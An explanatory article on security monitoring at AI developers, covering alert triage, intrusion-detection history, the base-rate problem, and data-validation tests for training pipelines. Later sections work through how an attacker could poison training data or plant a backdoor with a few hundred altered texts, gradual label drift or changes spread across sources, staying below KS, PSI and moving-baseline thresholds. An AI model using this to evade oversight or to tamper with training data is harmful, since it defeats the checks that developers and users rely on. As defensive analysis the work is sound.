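# Security monitoring of AI infrastructure with AI-driven security operations centres

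## What a security operations centre watches in an AI company

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems continuously and respond to signs of attack. Thousands exist, and no two are organised in quite the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, an American non-profit research company. At a small college, whoever runs the network may do this work as a side duty. Larger organisations centralise it under one authority, and some companies buy it as a service.

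Companies that develop AI models need to monitor staff accounts, laptops and email, as any other business does. Unlike most businesses, they also own very large collections of training data, clusters of specialised processors, and model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

In security monitoring, AI can be the system being protected or a tool for protecting systems. NIST, the US standards agency, separated these roles in a December 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Its "Secure" heading covers protecting AI systems, their data and their suppliers, while "Defend" covers using AI to sift alerts and help with the response. A third heading, "Thwart", covers attackers who use AI. The project continues as NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, with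 "SI" for "super intelligence", and in November 2026 the agency was still reviewing comments on the draft.

The newest security monitoring tools are AI triage agents, which are language models that can search a company's logs. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) contrast monitoring by fixed rules with agents that extend an investigation to related users and machines on their own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

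### One alert, from log record to containment

A hypothetical example shows how this monitoring usually works. An AI developer has a machine, called a processing worker, that converts incoming files into a uniform format. The worker opens a dataset that an outside user has uploaded. Seconds later, a program on the same machine reads a file of passwords and keys for the rest of the cluster. The operating system records the time, machine, account, program and file in its audit log. Records that systems produce about their own activity are called telemetry. They also cover logins, network connections and commands.

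A small forwarding program sends the line to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects telemetry in one place, applies detection rules and raises alerts. The records arrive in many formats. One product labels a sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and logs may come from different time zones. The SIEM has to reconcile these differences before it can compare records, as the Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains.

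A SIEM raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be hostile, when a record matches a rule written in advance to catch a particular act, such as a data-processing account reading a file of credentials. It can also flag departures from a baseline of normal activity, which is called anomaly detection. Both methods depend on the records reaching the SIEM. The Australian guidance gives the example of an organisation that has twelve directory servers, which manage accounts and permissions, but forwards logs from only ten. The SIEM cannot detect anything that happens on the other two.

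The alert now goes to a tier 1 analyst for triage, a first look that ends in dismissal or escalation. Quite often the activity has an innocent explanation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases "benign triggers": the rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that environment. In the paper's sample of 1,247 alerts, 433 came from a rule that fires on successful logins to a mail server, and none of these belonged to an attack. Another rule, for requests that a web server rejects as errors, fired 187 times, always because of the attack. The proportions could easily differ elsewhere, so the analyst has to check the local context. In the invented case, the innocent explanation might be a maintenance script that an engineer runs every Saturday. A wrong dismissal can do lasting harm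 because a closed alert may get no further review.

This analyst finds no such script and escalates to a tier 2 analyst, who investigates which dataset the worker had open, what it ran next, whether it contacted an outside address, and whether anyone has since used those keys on another machine. MITRE judges that records from the machines themselves are generally clearer on such questions than records of network traffic.

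If the answers point to an intruder, the centre takes the worker off the network, blocks traffic to the outside address and revokes the keys. Some centres automate part of this containment with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs a prepared "playbook" when a given event occurs. The Australian guidance warns that a badly configured playbook can treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt a service. At an AI developer, that service might be a training run on thousands of processors.

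Tier 3 analysts do the forensic work on major incidents and hunt for intruders that alerts have missed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes these three tiers, while *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes four. In practice, the boundaries between tiers are loose. There is no standard measure of the effort each task takes, so *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of such centres, draws on practitioners' experience to assume that triage takes 20% of the work on an alert, analysis 50% and documentation 30%.

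Security operations centres struggle with the volume of data. SIEMs at large enterprises take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioners' reports cited by Ndichu and colleagues. They also cite a measurement at one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. With a base rate that low, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Analysts cope by silencing whole classes of alert or by skimming for the ones marked severe, and a patient attacker can exploit both habits.

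### The systems of an AI developer

An AI developer's systems form a chain from raw data to a model that answers customers. The first part is the data pipeline, which collects, stores, cleans and labels data, then delivers it to a model. Crawlers and upload pages bring the data in, and worker machines clean it. Outside labelling firms employ people to tag items or rate a model's answers. The pipeline's machines install software from package mirrors, which are internal copies of public code libraries.

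Training clusters then turn the data into weights. They regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. Finished models go into a model registry, a catalogue of versions, and from there to the gateways. A gateway checks a customer's key, passes the request to the model and returns the answer.

| System | Telemetry it yields | What an attacker would want there |
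|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Addresses fetched, uploads by account and time, file sizes | To plant material that will end up in training |
| Storage | Reads, writes, deletions and permission changes, by account | Private data to copy; datasets to alter |
| Processing workers | Programs started, files opened, outbound connections | To run code beside valuable credentials; to change data in passing |
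| Outside labelling firms | Logins to the labelling tool, who labelled what and when, files exchanged | Instructions that reveal training methods; labels to falsify |
| Package mirrors | Which machine installed which version, requests for new packages | To place a malicious library on many machines at once |
| Training clusters | Jobs submitted, accounts used, processor load, traffic between machines | Computing power, research secrets, weights in memory |
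| Checkpoints | Access requests and approvals, reads and copies of very large files | The model weights |
| Model registry | Uploads, approvals, version changes | To swap an approved model for one with hidden behaviour |
| Serving gateways | Keys used, requests and their volume, prompts, tool use | Customers' prompts, stolen keys, enough answers to imitate the model |

The developer has the least telemetry from machines it does not own. A labelling firm's laptops, for example, send their security data to that firm's own security staff, if it has any, and the developer sees only the firm's activity on the developer's systems.

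OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) treated unreleased model weights as the most important asset to protect in its research environment. Access to the storage that held them required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. The network blocked all outbound connections except those to listed destinations. Such controls also make suspicious activity easier to spot. If legitimate jobs may contact only a short list of addresses, a refused connection is worth investigating, and so is a large read of weights without approval. OpenAI deliberately withheld the details of its detection systems, which is sensible but leaves outsiders knowing much more about how AI companies secure their systems than about how they monitor them.

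Some of the telemetry in the table has no counterpart in an ordinary office network. *Defending AI Systems*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that companies capture prompt logs, the model's activity as it answers, the tools it runs and changes to its stored memory. The NIST draft, as summarised by the National Law Review, also urges organisations to keep inventories of models, agents, keys and datasets, along with maps of end-to-end data flows, partly to help detect anomalies.

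### Why normal activity is hard to define

Much of an AI company's routine work would look alarming at a bank. For example, its machines open files from strangers, some of which contain code. A dataset may come with its own loading script, and some common model file formats can run instructions as soon as a program opens them. Software companies have long known this danger from their build systems, which compile and test new code. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) observes that teams give build systems dedicated machines, narrow permissions and controlled network access because they know that each run executes code. Data pipelines also execute code, but teams regard them as just data processing and leave them outside those controls.

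In July 2026 an intruder entered Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, through a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", though this generalises from one case. Models are another source of untrusted code, because they write and run programs during training. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that executes such code.

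The centre also watches service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. A few of them read enormous volumes of data, because a training run reads the whole dataset, perhaps several times. At most companies, an account that suddenly reads everything in storage is a classic sign of theft, but at an AI company it may be a routine training job. An intruder who takes over such an account gains its permissions and can read large amounts of data without looking unusual. A rule based on volume alone will either miss the theft or raise an alert at every training run. One remedy is to reduce the accounts' permissions. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it was reducing standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them, and removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

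The jobs are brief and differ from one another. In 2024, OpenAI described the workloads as "diverse and rapidly evolving". A researcher may start several hundred small experiments in an afternoon, each in a container, an isolated software environment that disappears when the job ends. Next week's experiments may use different libraries, read different data and connect to different machines. MITRE advises a centre to learn the typical patterns between users and services, and the Australian guidance recommends a baseline of business as usual. Both assume that normal activity stays stable long enough for someone to learn it.

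Logs from short-lived machines also have to be collected quickly, because a record that has not left the container in time may vanish with it. CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study that an OpenAI engineer presented in November 2025, reports that OpenAI processes more than nine petabytes (nine million gigabytes) of logs a day. Most of these presumably serve engineers rather than security staff. On the busiest machines, the forwarding program ran short of processor time and dropped records, which can leave a security team unable to see what happened there. The engineer traced the waste to a needless check of file size after every write. Changing one setting halved the program's processor use, freed 30,000 processor cores and removed the largest source of lost logs.

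### Unauthorised access and data manipulation

All these difficulties concern activity that usually leaves a record. Unauthorised access means reading, copying or running something without permission. The intruder has to log in, start programs, open files and send data somewhere, and each step can leave a record. That record may be hard to find among billions of others, or the intruder may delete it, which is one reason to forward logs promptly to a central store.

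Data manipulation is any unauthorised change to data, including adding or deleting items and altering labels. It is called data poisoning when the aim is to change how a model trained on the data behaves. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives the example of fake reviews that make a model favour certain products. Suppose the reviewers register accounts and post through the normal form. The developer's crawler fetches the page at its usual hour, and a worker cleans and stores the text. Every log record of this is accurate and looks normal. The same is true when a contractor at a labelling firm uses a valid account to mark dangerous answers as safe. Both the reviewers and the contractor use access they were given, and the harm lies in the content they submit, which access logs do not record.

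A security operations centre in an AI company has to watch both its logs and its data. Manipulation of a model often begins with a break-in, which an ordinary SIEM is the right tool to catch. For example, an intruder who edits a stored dataset leaves a write record with an account and a time. When a change comes through a permitted channel, the logs can look normal and all access is authorised, so the centre has to examine the data. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC* suggests looking for shifts in the distribution of labels or an unexpected mix of sources, but concedes that each of these signals is weak on its own. IBM, which sells security monitoring, also argues that traditional centres are watching the wrong layer, but that claim is too broad given the break-ins that logs can reveal.

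Those signals also have innocent causes. New instructions to labellers will shift the labels, and a new supplier will change the mix of sources. IBM says, without giving figures, that when a model malfunctions, companies tend to treat it as an engineering problem, and data scientists retune the model without anyone asking whether an adversary was involved. Security staff might ask, but they seldom know what the data should look like, and the data scientists who do know are not on call for alerts.

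## Detecting intruders from logs, 1987 to the 2010s

Most detection methods in a modern SIEM are older than the SIEM itself. In the 1980s, large shared computers already kept audit records of what their users did, but a person had to read them, and there were soon too many to read. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) estimated that a site with a couple of dozen users could produce a million audit records a day. Researchers developed two ways for software to analyse the records instead, which were rules (also called signatures) and anomaly detection.

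### Rules that match known attacks

Detection rules can be simple. One rule from SigmaHQ, a public collection of them, covers certutil, a Windows program that manages security certificates and can also turn any file into plain text. Attackers use it to disguise files before sending them out. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) reproduces the rule, which raises an alert when a single log record shows certutil starting with "-encode" in its command line. The rule does not check who ran the program or what else happened that day, so it takes little compute to run, and an analyst can see at once why it fired.

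But an attacker who encodes the file with another program will not trigger the rule. Axelsson reports that in tests commissioned by DARPA, the US military research agency, in the late 1990s, rule-based detectors did much worse on new attacks than on known ones. A broader rule would catch more variants, but also more innocent activity. Even the narrow certutil rule has a note from its author saying that legitimate use will trigger it.

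*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting malicious network traffic, found the same trade-off at a working security operations centre. Rules that matched a general characteristic of such traffic caused significantly more unnecessary work than specific ones. So did rules that fired on failed attacks as readily as on successful ones.

### Denning's model of normal behaviour

Dorothy Denning, then at the Californian research institute SRI International, set out the main alternative in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that people who exploit a system's weaknesses use the system abnormally. If so, software that compares activity with a profile of normal use can detect attacks that nobody has described in advance.

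The model starts from audit records, each of which lists a subject (a user or a program), an action, an object such as a file, any error, the resources used and the time. The software uses these records to build profiles, each covering one measure of how a subject, or a group of subjects, behaves towards an object. The measure can be a count of events, the time between two events, or the amount of a resource used, such as processor time. When a new observation does not fit a profile, the software writes an anomaly record containing the event, the time and the profile it violated.

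Denning proposed several tests of fit. The simplest compares a count with a fixed limit, such as ten password failures within a short period. Another uses the mean and standard deviation of past observations. Suppose a researcher opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is four standard deviations from the mean. The normal range runs from 0 to 80 files, and a day with 81 produces an anomaly record. Other tests in the paper combine several measures, or use the probability that one type of event follows another.

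It is hard to know how often harmless days will fall outside the limit. Denning pointed out that, by Chebyshev's inequality, the chance is at most 1 in 16 (6.25%) at four standard deviations, whatever the data look like. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the chance is only about 6 in 100,000. Real behaviour rarely follows one, since people have deadlines, holidays and new projects, so the false-positive rate could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range.

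SRI built a working system from the model, then a successor called NIDES. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes the successor's algorithm in full. NIDES compared a subject's recent activity with a long-term profile. Older activity gradually lost weight in the profile, so it could adapt when someone changed roles. Axelsson notes that an attacker can teach any system that learns this way to treat illegitimate activity as normal. For example, an intruder who copies slightly more data each week may never exceed the limit for raising an alarm.

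Profiles of single accounts also miss an intruder who moves between accounts and machines. Someone who logs in to one machine with a stolen password, and from there to a second machine under another name, can look like two people having ordinary sessions. Snapp and colleagues addressed this in *DIDS (Distributed Intrusion Detection System)* (1991) with a prototype that gave each person who entered the network a single identity and tracked it from machine to machine, whatever account name the person used. A modern SIEM correlates events in a similar way, by joining records that share an account, address or machine within a short period.

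Baselines have since come to cover machines as well as people. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the standard tools of a security operations centre now include "user and entity behaviour analytics", where an entity may be a laptop, a server or a machine account. Machine accounts can be easier to model than people. A backup program that reads the same folders at two o'clock every morning would not normally start browsing at noon, so a single departure may justify a look, provided the program's job has not changed.

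### The base-rate argument

By the late 1990s researchers were comparing detectors by their recall and false-positive rates. Axelsson showed that a detector can score well on both and still be useless as an alarm system, because intrusions are so rare.

Let p be the base rate (the share of events that are hostile), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N events, pN are hostile, and the detector flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and the detector flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision, the share of flagged events that really are hostile, is therefore:

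precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Axelsson imagined a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. That makes 20 hostile records, so p is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 harmless records along with about 20 hostile ones. Its precision would be 19.8 / 1,019.8, or about 2%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 99% recall |
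|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

An alert has even odds of being real when the false-positive rate f equals rp / (1 − p), which comes to about 2 in 100,000. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert every five days, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 false alerts every day. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance more than the ability to recognise attacks.

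Because intrusions are so rare, accuracy is also a poor measure. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of these records correctly. The absence of an alert is almost always right, so an analyst learns very little from it.

In 2000, nobody had tested how many false intrusion alarms people would tolerate. Axelsson turned to studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, the anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, though the best rule-based detector in the DARPA tests came close to the required level.

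Axelsson acknowledged that the rate of two intrusions a day was an assumption, and the model treats all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Neither point strengthens the case for the detectors. Most organisations would hope for far fewer intrusions, and a lower base rate lowers precision.

### Why machine learning struggled

By 2010 machine learning was filtering spam, recommending products and reading handwriting. Researchers had also published many anomaly detectors based on it, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this contrast in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

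"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. The "closed world" is the assumption that the training examples cover everything a system will encounter. A spam filter comes reasonably close to satisfying it, since it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and new spam tends to resemble old spam. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspicious, so it needs complete examples of normal activity, which are never available on a real network.

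Errors also do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may do serious damage. In normal network traffic, the number of connections, their length and the amount of data they carry can swing widely within minutes. Averaging over hours gives a steadier picture but may hide a brief attack.

Researchers had little good data for testing their detectors. Organisations seldom share their traffic because it contains private information, so many papers relied on the DARPA tests and a dataset derived from them. By 2010 these were more than ten years old. They were also simulations, so a detector could score well by picking up a quirk in how the engineers had generated the attacks. The shortage persists. When Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of ranking alerts in *Can Risk-Based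 Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, they found only one public dataset that met their requirements and had to build most of the others themselves.

Sommer and Paxson's most lasting objection concerned what they called the semantic gap. An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but the operator needs to know what happened and whether it matters. That depends partly on local policy. A large transfer to a foreign university may be routine at a physics laboratory but a dismissal offence at a bank, and a detector cannot learn from traffic data which policy applies.

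They still saw a use for machine learning, but advised choosing a narrow task, deciding exactly which attacks the detector should find, and examining why it succeeds or fails on particular cases. A detector for one type of attack on one type of server has a much smaller range of normal behaviour to learn.

### What grouping related alerts can do

The base-rate calculation treats every record separately, but an intrusion usually leaves several traces. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. If the centre raises an alert only when both fire, recall falls to 98%, but the false-positive rate drops to one in a million, and precision on the same million records rises from 2% to 95%.

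Real detectors are seldom independent, because a maintenance script that sets off one rule is quite likely to set off another, so the actual gain is smaller. Uetz and colleagues measured the gain for risk-based alerting, a method in use since 2018 that gives alerts a higher score when other alerts occur on the same machine or account at around the same time. In one of their examples, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic would each be too minor to investigate, but all three on one machine within a day may indicate that malware has arrived and is sending out data.

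The researchers tested five ways of scoring alerts on eight datasets. They measured each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the severity label on each rule averaged 0.72. Counting how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour averaged 0.87, and a weighted combination of all five methods reached 0.92. Ranking by rarity alone did no better than chance on average, which supports Sommer and Paxson's distinction between unusual and hostile activity, at least for alerts that rules have already selected.

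Grouping let analysts skip most of the false alerts, but where attacks were rare, most of the alerts left to read were still false. In the dataset with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from the attack, and the combined method placed 43 of them in the top tenth of the ranking. An analyst who read only that tenth would skip more than 8,000 alerts and miss only one true alert, but about 95% of the alerts they read would be false. In the dataset with the next-lowest base rate, the top tenth held 50 of 51 true alerts, and about 73% of its alerts were false.

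Much of the benefit also depends on waiting around half an hour, because the best version looks at alerts both before and after the one it is scoring. When the researchers restricted the method to earlier alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. The delay may not matter in an intrusion that unfolds over weeks, but an intruder with stolen keys can do a lot in half an hour. An attacker who knows about the method can also spread the steps out to evade it, although a single step often sets off several rules at once.

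Reports from companies that use risk-based alerting are encouraging but anecdotal. One company said the share of its alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Seven of the eight test datasets came from simulated networks, and in all eight the attack made up a far larger share of alerts than most centres can expect.

### A training job that looks like theft

A training cluster has all of these problems. Suppose researchers at an AI developer start 100 jobs a day in which an account reads a whole dataset for the first time, and once a year an intruder uses a hijacked account to steal a dataset in the same way. A detector that flags every first full read will catch the theft, but it will also flag 36,500 legitimate jobs that year. Each flag is statistically correct, because each read was new for its account. A longer baseline won't help while the experiments keep changing.

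Knowing why a read happened is more useful than knowing its size. The cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, records who submitted each job, and the job's configuration file normally names the data it needs. If the centre joins these records to the storage logs, it can ignore a full read by a scheduled job that lists the dataset, and flag one that has no corresponding job. If this clears 99% of the legitimate reads, one false alert a day remains, which an analyst can easily check.

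Baselines can also describe a type of job instead of an account. A job that tests a finished model should read a small set of questions, so reading all the training data would be unusual, even from an account that often does so for other jobs. A normal-looking job submitted by an intruder under a stolen identity would still fit the baselines. To catch that intruder, the centre has to notice an unusual login beforehand or an attempt to move the data out afterwards.

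Grouping alerts may work less well on a training cluster than in an office. A new experiment often installs unfamiliar libraries, starts programs that the machine has never run and connects to new storage, all within a few minutes. This could trigger several different rules together, the pattern that risk-based alerting treats as most suspicious. Uetz and colleagues did not test a training cluster, so their results may not apply to one.

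### Alert overload

The closest thing to a published measurement from a training cluster is *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's machines serve more than 17,000 researchers. Between 2018 and 2022, its monitoring software raised 115 million alerts, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. The paper reports that only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a real attack. The security team had nine members, so even the quietest days brought more than 2,600 alerts per member.

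About half the alerts (49%) were benign triggers, set off by legitimate activity, and at least another 27% came from attacks that failed. Only 11 attacks succeeded in the whole period, so on most days there was probably no successful attack to find. When an attack did succeed, the alerts arrived in bulk. In November 2021 an intruder got into a server through a badly configured database and downloaded files to it within two minutes. The intruder then used the server to try logging in to other organisations' machines, which set off 1,069 alerts of a single type. Those alerts showed what the intruder did with the server after the break-in had succeeded.

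Despite this volume, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. A centre can therefore have far too many alerts and still lack the ones it needs. The figures are a lower bound because the study had no alerts from the machines themselves. But parts of this network are open to researchers anywhere in the world, so it probably attracts more failed attacks than a company's private cluster would.

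Since 2020 the centre has blocked some of the offending addresses automatically. People still do most of the investigation. In the centre's records of 227 successful attacks over two decades, staff detected 66% on the day they happened, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

Other centres report very different volumes. *From Hype to ROI* cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and nearly 1,000 at the largest organisations, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. Some of the gap probably arises because people count different things. At the centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), systems raised thousands of alerts a day in December 2025, and filtering reduced these to hundreds that needed manual investigation. Analysts there took 10 to 20 minutes over each serious alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. Over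 half the alerts in a sample of 596 had no precedent, so analysts could not repeat an earlier decision.

Ndichu and colleagues propose three signs of alert fatigue that a centre could measure: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The evidence for that decline is mainly self-reported. Alert fatigue can have serious consequences. Before the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, security tools raised alerts, but the operations centre did not act on them in time.

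Maintainers usually fix a noisy rule by adding an exception. For example, one SigmaHQ rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so in 2022 a maintainer added one condition to exclude machine accounts. The change was reasonable, but the rule no longer fires when a machine account deletes such a task for any other reason.

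These exceptions accumulate. Over nine years of changes to the SigmaHQ collection, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U counted 1,642 additions of exceptions and only 304 removals. They estimate that 87% of exceptions are still in force three years later. An exception was just as likely to persist when its rule was the only one in the collection for a given attack technique. These figures come from a public collection, and individual centres may maintain their own rules better, but the incentives are probably similar everywhere. An analyst dealing with a noisy rule has a good reason to add an exception, while removing it later requires finding out why it was added, and usually nobody is responsible for doing that.

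## Monitoring data pipelines for faults and tampering, from 2017

Access logs show who touched a dataset, but someone also has to check whether the data still make sense. Data engineers have monitoring tools for this, built mainly to catch accidents. Suppose a new release of the Facebook app breaks its audio, an example from work at Meta in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). A model that ranks posts then receives wrong values for anything related to sound. Many such models retrain every few hours or days, often before engineers can fix the bug, so the model learns from the wrong values. When the audio works again, the model's performance drops a second time. Testing the retrained model on held-back data may not reveal the problem, because those data probably contain the same fault.

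Companies therefore check data before training models on it. In 2017, Google described automatic data checks as part of TFX, its platform for training and deploying models. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms, and that companies should look after data as they do any other production asset.

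### Schema, volume and freshness checks

Google's method starts with a schema, a written description of what each column of a dataset should contain. For a set of labelled conversations, the schema might require some text, a rating from 1 to 5, and a label of either "safe" or "unsafe". Software compares each new batch with the schema and reports problems such as a missing column or a rating of 7. These checks take little computing power, and their alerts are easy to understand. But they miss a dangerous answer labelled "safe", because the schema allows that label. Meta already had schema checks when it began building a better system, and Shankar and colleagues call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

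Volume checks count the records in a batch, while freshness checks look at when the batch arrived. Databricks, whose platform many businesses use to store and process data, now automates both. Its tool, described in *Anomaly detection*, uses a table's history to predict when the next update is due and marks the table as stale if the update is unusually late. It also predicts a range for the number of rows written in 24 hours and marks the table as incomplete if the count falls below that range.

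The tool does not flag counts above the range. This is reasonable for finding outages, in which data go missing, but an attacker who adds records will not trigger an alert. A security team would also want an upper limit.

### Testing for a changed distribution

A batch can arrive on time, at its usual size and in the right format, and still differ from earlier batches. Engineers look for such changes by comparing distributions, the shares of records that take each value. A standard method is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of records in the first batch at or below x, and let G(x) be the same share in the second batch. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

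D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

If both batches came from the same unchanged source, chance alone would still produce some gap. For large batches of n and m records, D exceeds the following threshold only 5% of the time:

1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

For two batches of 10 million texts each, where x is the length of a text, the threshold is 1.358 × √(2 / 10,000,000), or about 0.061%. If the batches otherwise matched exactly, about 6,100 texts would have to cross the same length in the same direction to trigger the test, for instance by growing from under 500 characters to over 500.

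In one 2025 experiment, researchers needed about 250 documents to plant a backdoor. If an attacker alters 250 texts here, each can move the gap by at most 0.00001%, so together they can move it by at most 0.0025%, which is 1/24 of the threshold. The chance of an alert then rises from 5% to no more than about 7%.

The KS test is also too sensitive to harmless changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built a credit-scoring model. In a later sample of 100,000 customers, 50.5% are male. The KS test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, although few bankers would care about the difference. With 10 million records, ordinary weekend variation could trigger an alert. Testing 10,000 columns at the 5% level would produce about 500 false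 alerts per batch even if nothing had changed.

Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a change instead of asking whether chance could explain it. The analyst sorts records into groups, such as income bands. If q is a group's share in the old data and P its share in the new data, then:

PSI = sum over all groups of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give 0.25 as the threshold for a large change, while Databricks' *Data profiling metric tables* gives 0.2. These cut-offs have little statistical basis because they ignore the number of records and groups. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one batch but not in the other.

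In the bank's example, the PSI is only 0.0001. For small changes, the index grows with the square of the change, so it tolerates harmless changes but is also much less sensitive to tampering. If ten groups each hold a tenth of the 10 million texts, moving 250 texts from one group to another gives a PSI of about 0.00000001.

The KS test needs values with a natural order, such as text lengths. PSI also works for categories such as labels. Another common measure for categories is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any one category's share. Google's open-source tool TensorFlow Data Validation uses it to compare successive days of training data. Google Cloud's BigQuery database also uses it by default, with a threshold of 0.3 that users can lower. At 0.3, the share of "safe" labels could rise from 60% to 85% without an alert.

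| Test | Threshold | Change needed in a batch of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 5% level | About 6,100 records crossing the same value in the same direction |
| PSI, ten equal groups | 0.1 | About 650,000 records moving from one group to another |
| L-infinity | 0.3 | About 3 million records switching from one category to another |

Such tests find outages, like a supplier's feed that suddenly contains only blanks, and crude tampering, like an attacker relabelling a third of a dataset, but they miss small, careful changes.

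One way to make them more sensitive is to test parts of the data separately. Suppose the 10 million texts come from 2,000 websites, with 5,000 from each. Comparing one site's texts with its previous 5,000 gives a threshold of 2.7%, or 136 texts, so an attacker who lengthens 250 texts on a single site would probably exceed it. But 2,000 tests at the 5% level also produce about 100 false alerts per batch. A stricter level that allows only one false alert raises the threshold to 204 texts, which is still below the attacker's 250. The attacker's best reply is to spread the changes out, for example by altering 25 texts on each of ten sites, which would keep every site far below the threshold.

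Text is harder to check than numbers. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that earlier validation tools raised many false alerts on text columns in production data. The paper's method infers a column's usual pattern from a company's other data. This works for machine-generated text, such as dates and product codes, but ordinary prose has no such pattern. Engineers can test its length, language or source, but an attacker can change the content while keeping all of these normal.

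### Normal change and moving baselines

Most changes in a company's data have innocent causes, such as Black Friday sales or people using apps differently at weekends. Engineers at Meta once set alerts for any column whose share of filled-in values fell by more than 30%. So many alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took a lot of work and they eventually abandoned the method.

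Meta's replacement, GATE, summarises each day's data and compares the summary with that of each of several earlier days, so a Monday is not compared only with the Sunday before. It also groups columns that tend to change together, because a single fault can otherwise raise an alert for each of them. In a case study on Instagram's data, Shankar and colleagues found that GATE's precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Databricks says its monitoring agents learn seasonal patterns, but gives no comparable measurement.

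Better precision for engineers doesn't necessarily help a security team. Meta counts a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse. This suits engineers who maintain a ranking model, because models tolerate many small errors and blocking every imperfect batch would leave the model outdated. But a backdoored model can perform normally until someone uses the trigger. In that case, Meta's definition would not count the data that planted the backdoor as corrupted, so a tool could ignore that data and still be working as intended.

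Slow changes can defeat even a well-tuned alert. A common rule works like Denning's mean and standard deviation test, comparing each day's value with those of the past seven days. Suppose 60% of labels are "safe" on an average day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the rule raises an alert when the share is more than three standard deviations from the seven-day average. An attacker with access to the labelling tool raises the share by 0.2 points a day. After the first week, each day's share is typically 0.8 points above the seven-day average. But the rise has also increased the standard deviation to nearly 0.6 points, so the limit is now about 1.7 points. The rise alone therefore doesn't trigger an alert, though random variation may still cause an occasional one, as it did before the attack. After 30 days the share of "safe" labels has reached 66%, an increase of 15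 times the original standard deviation.

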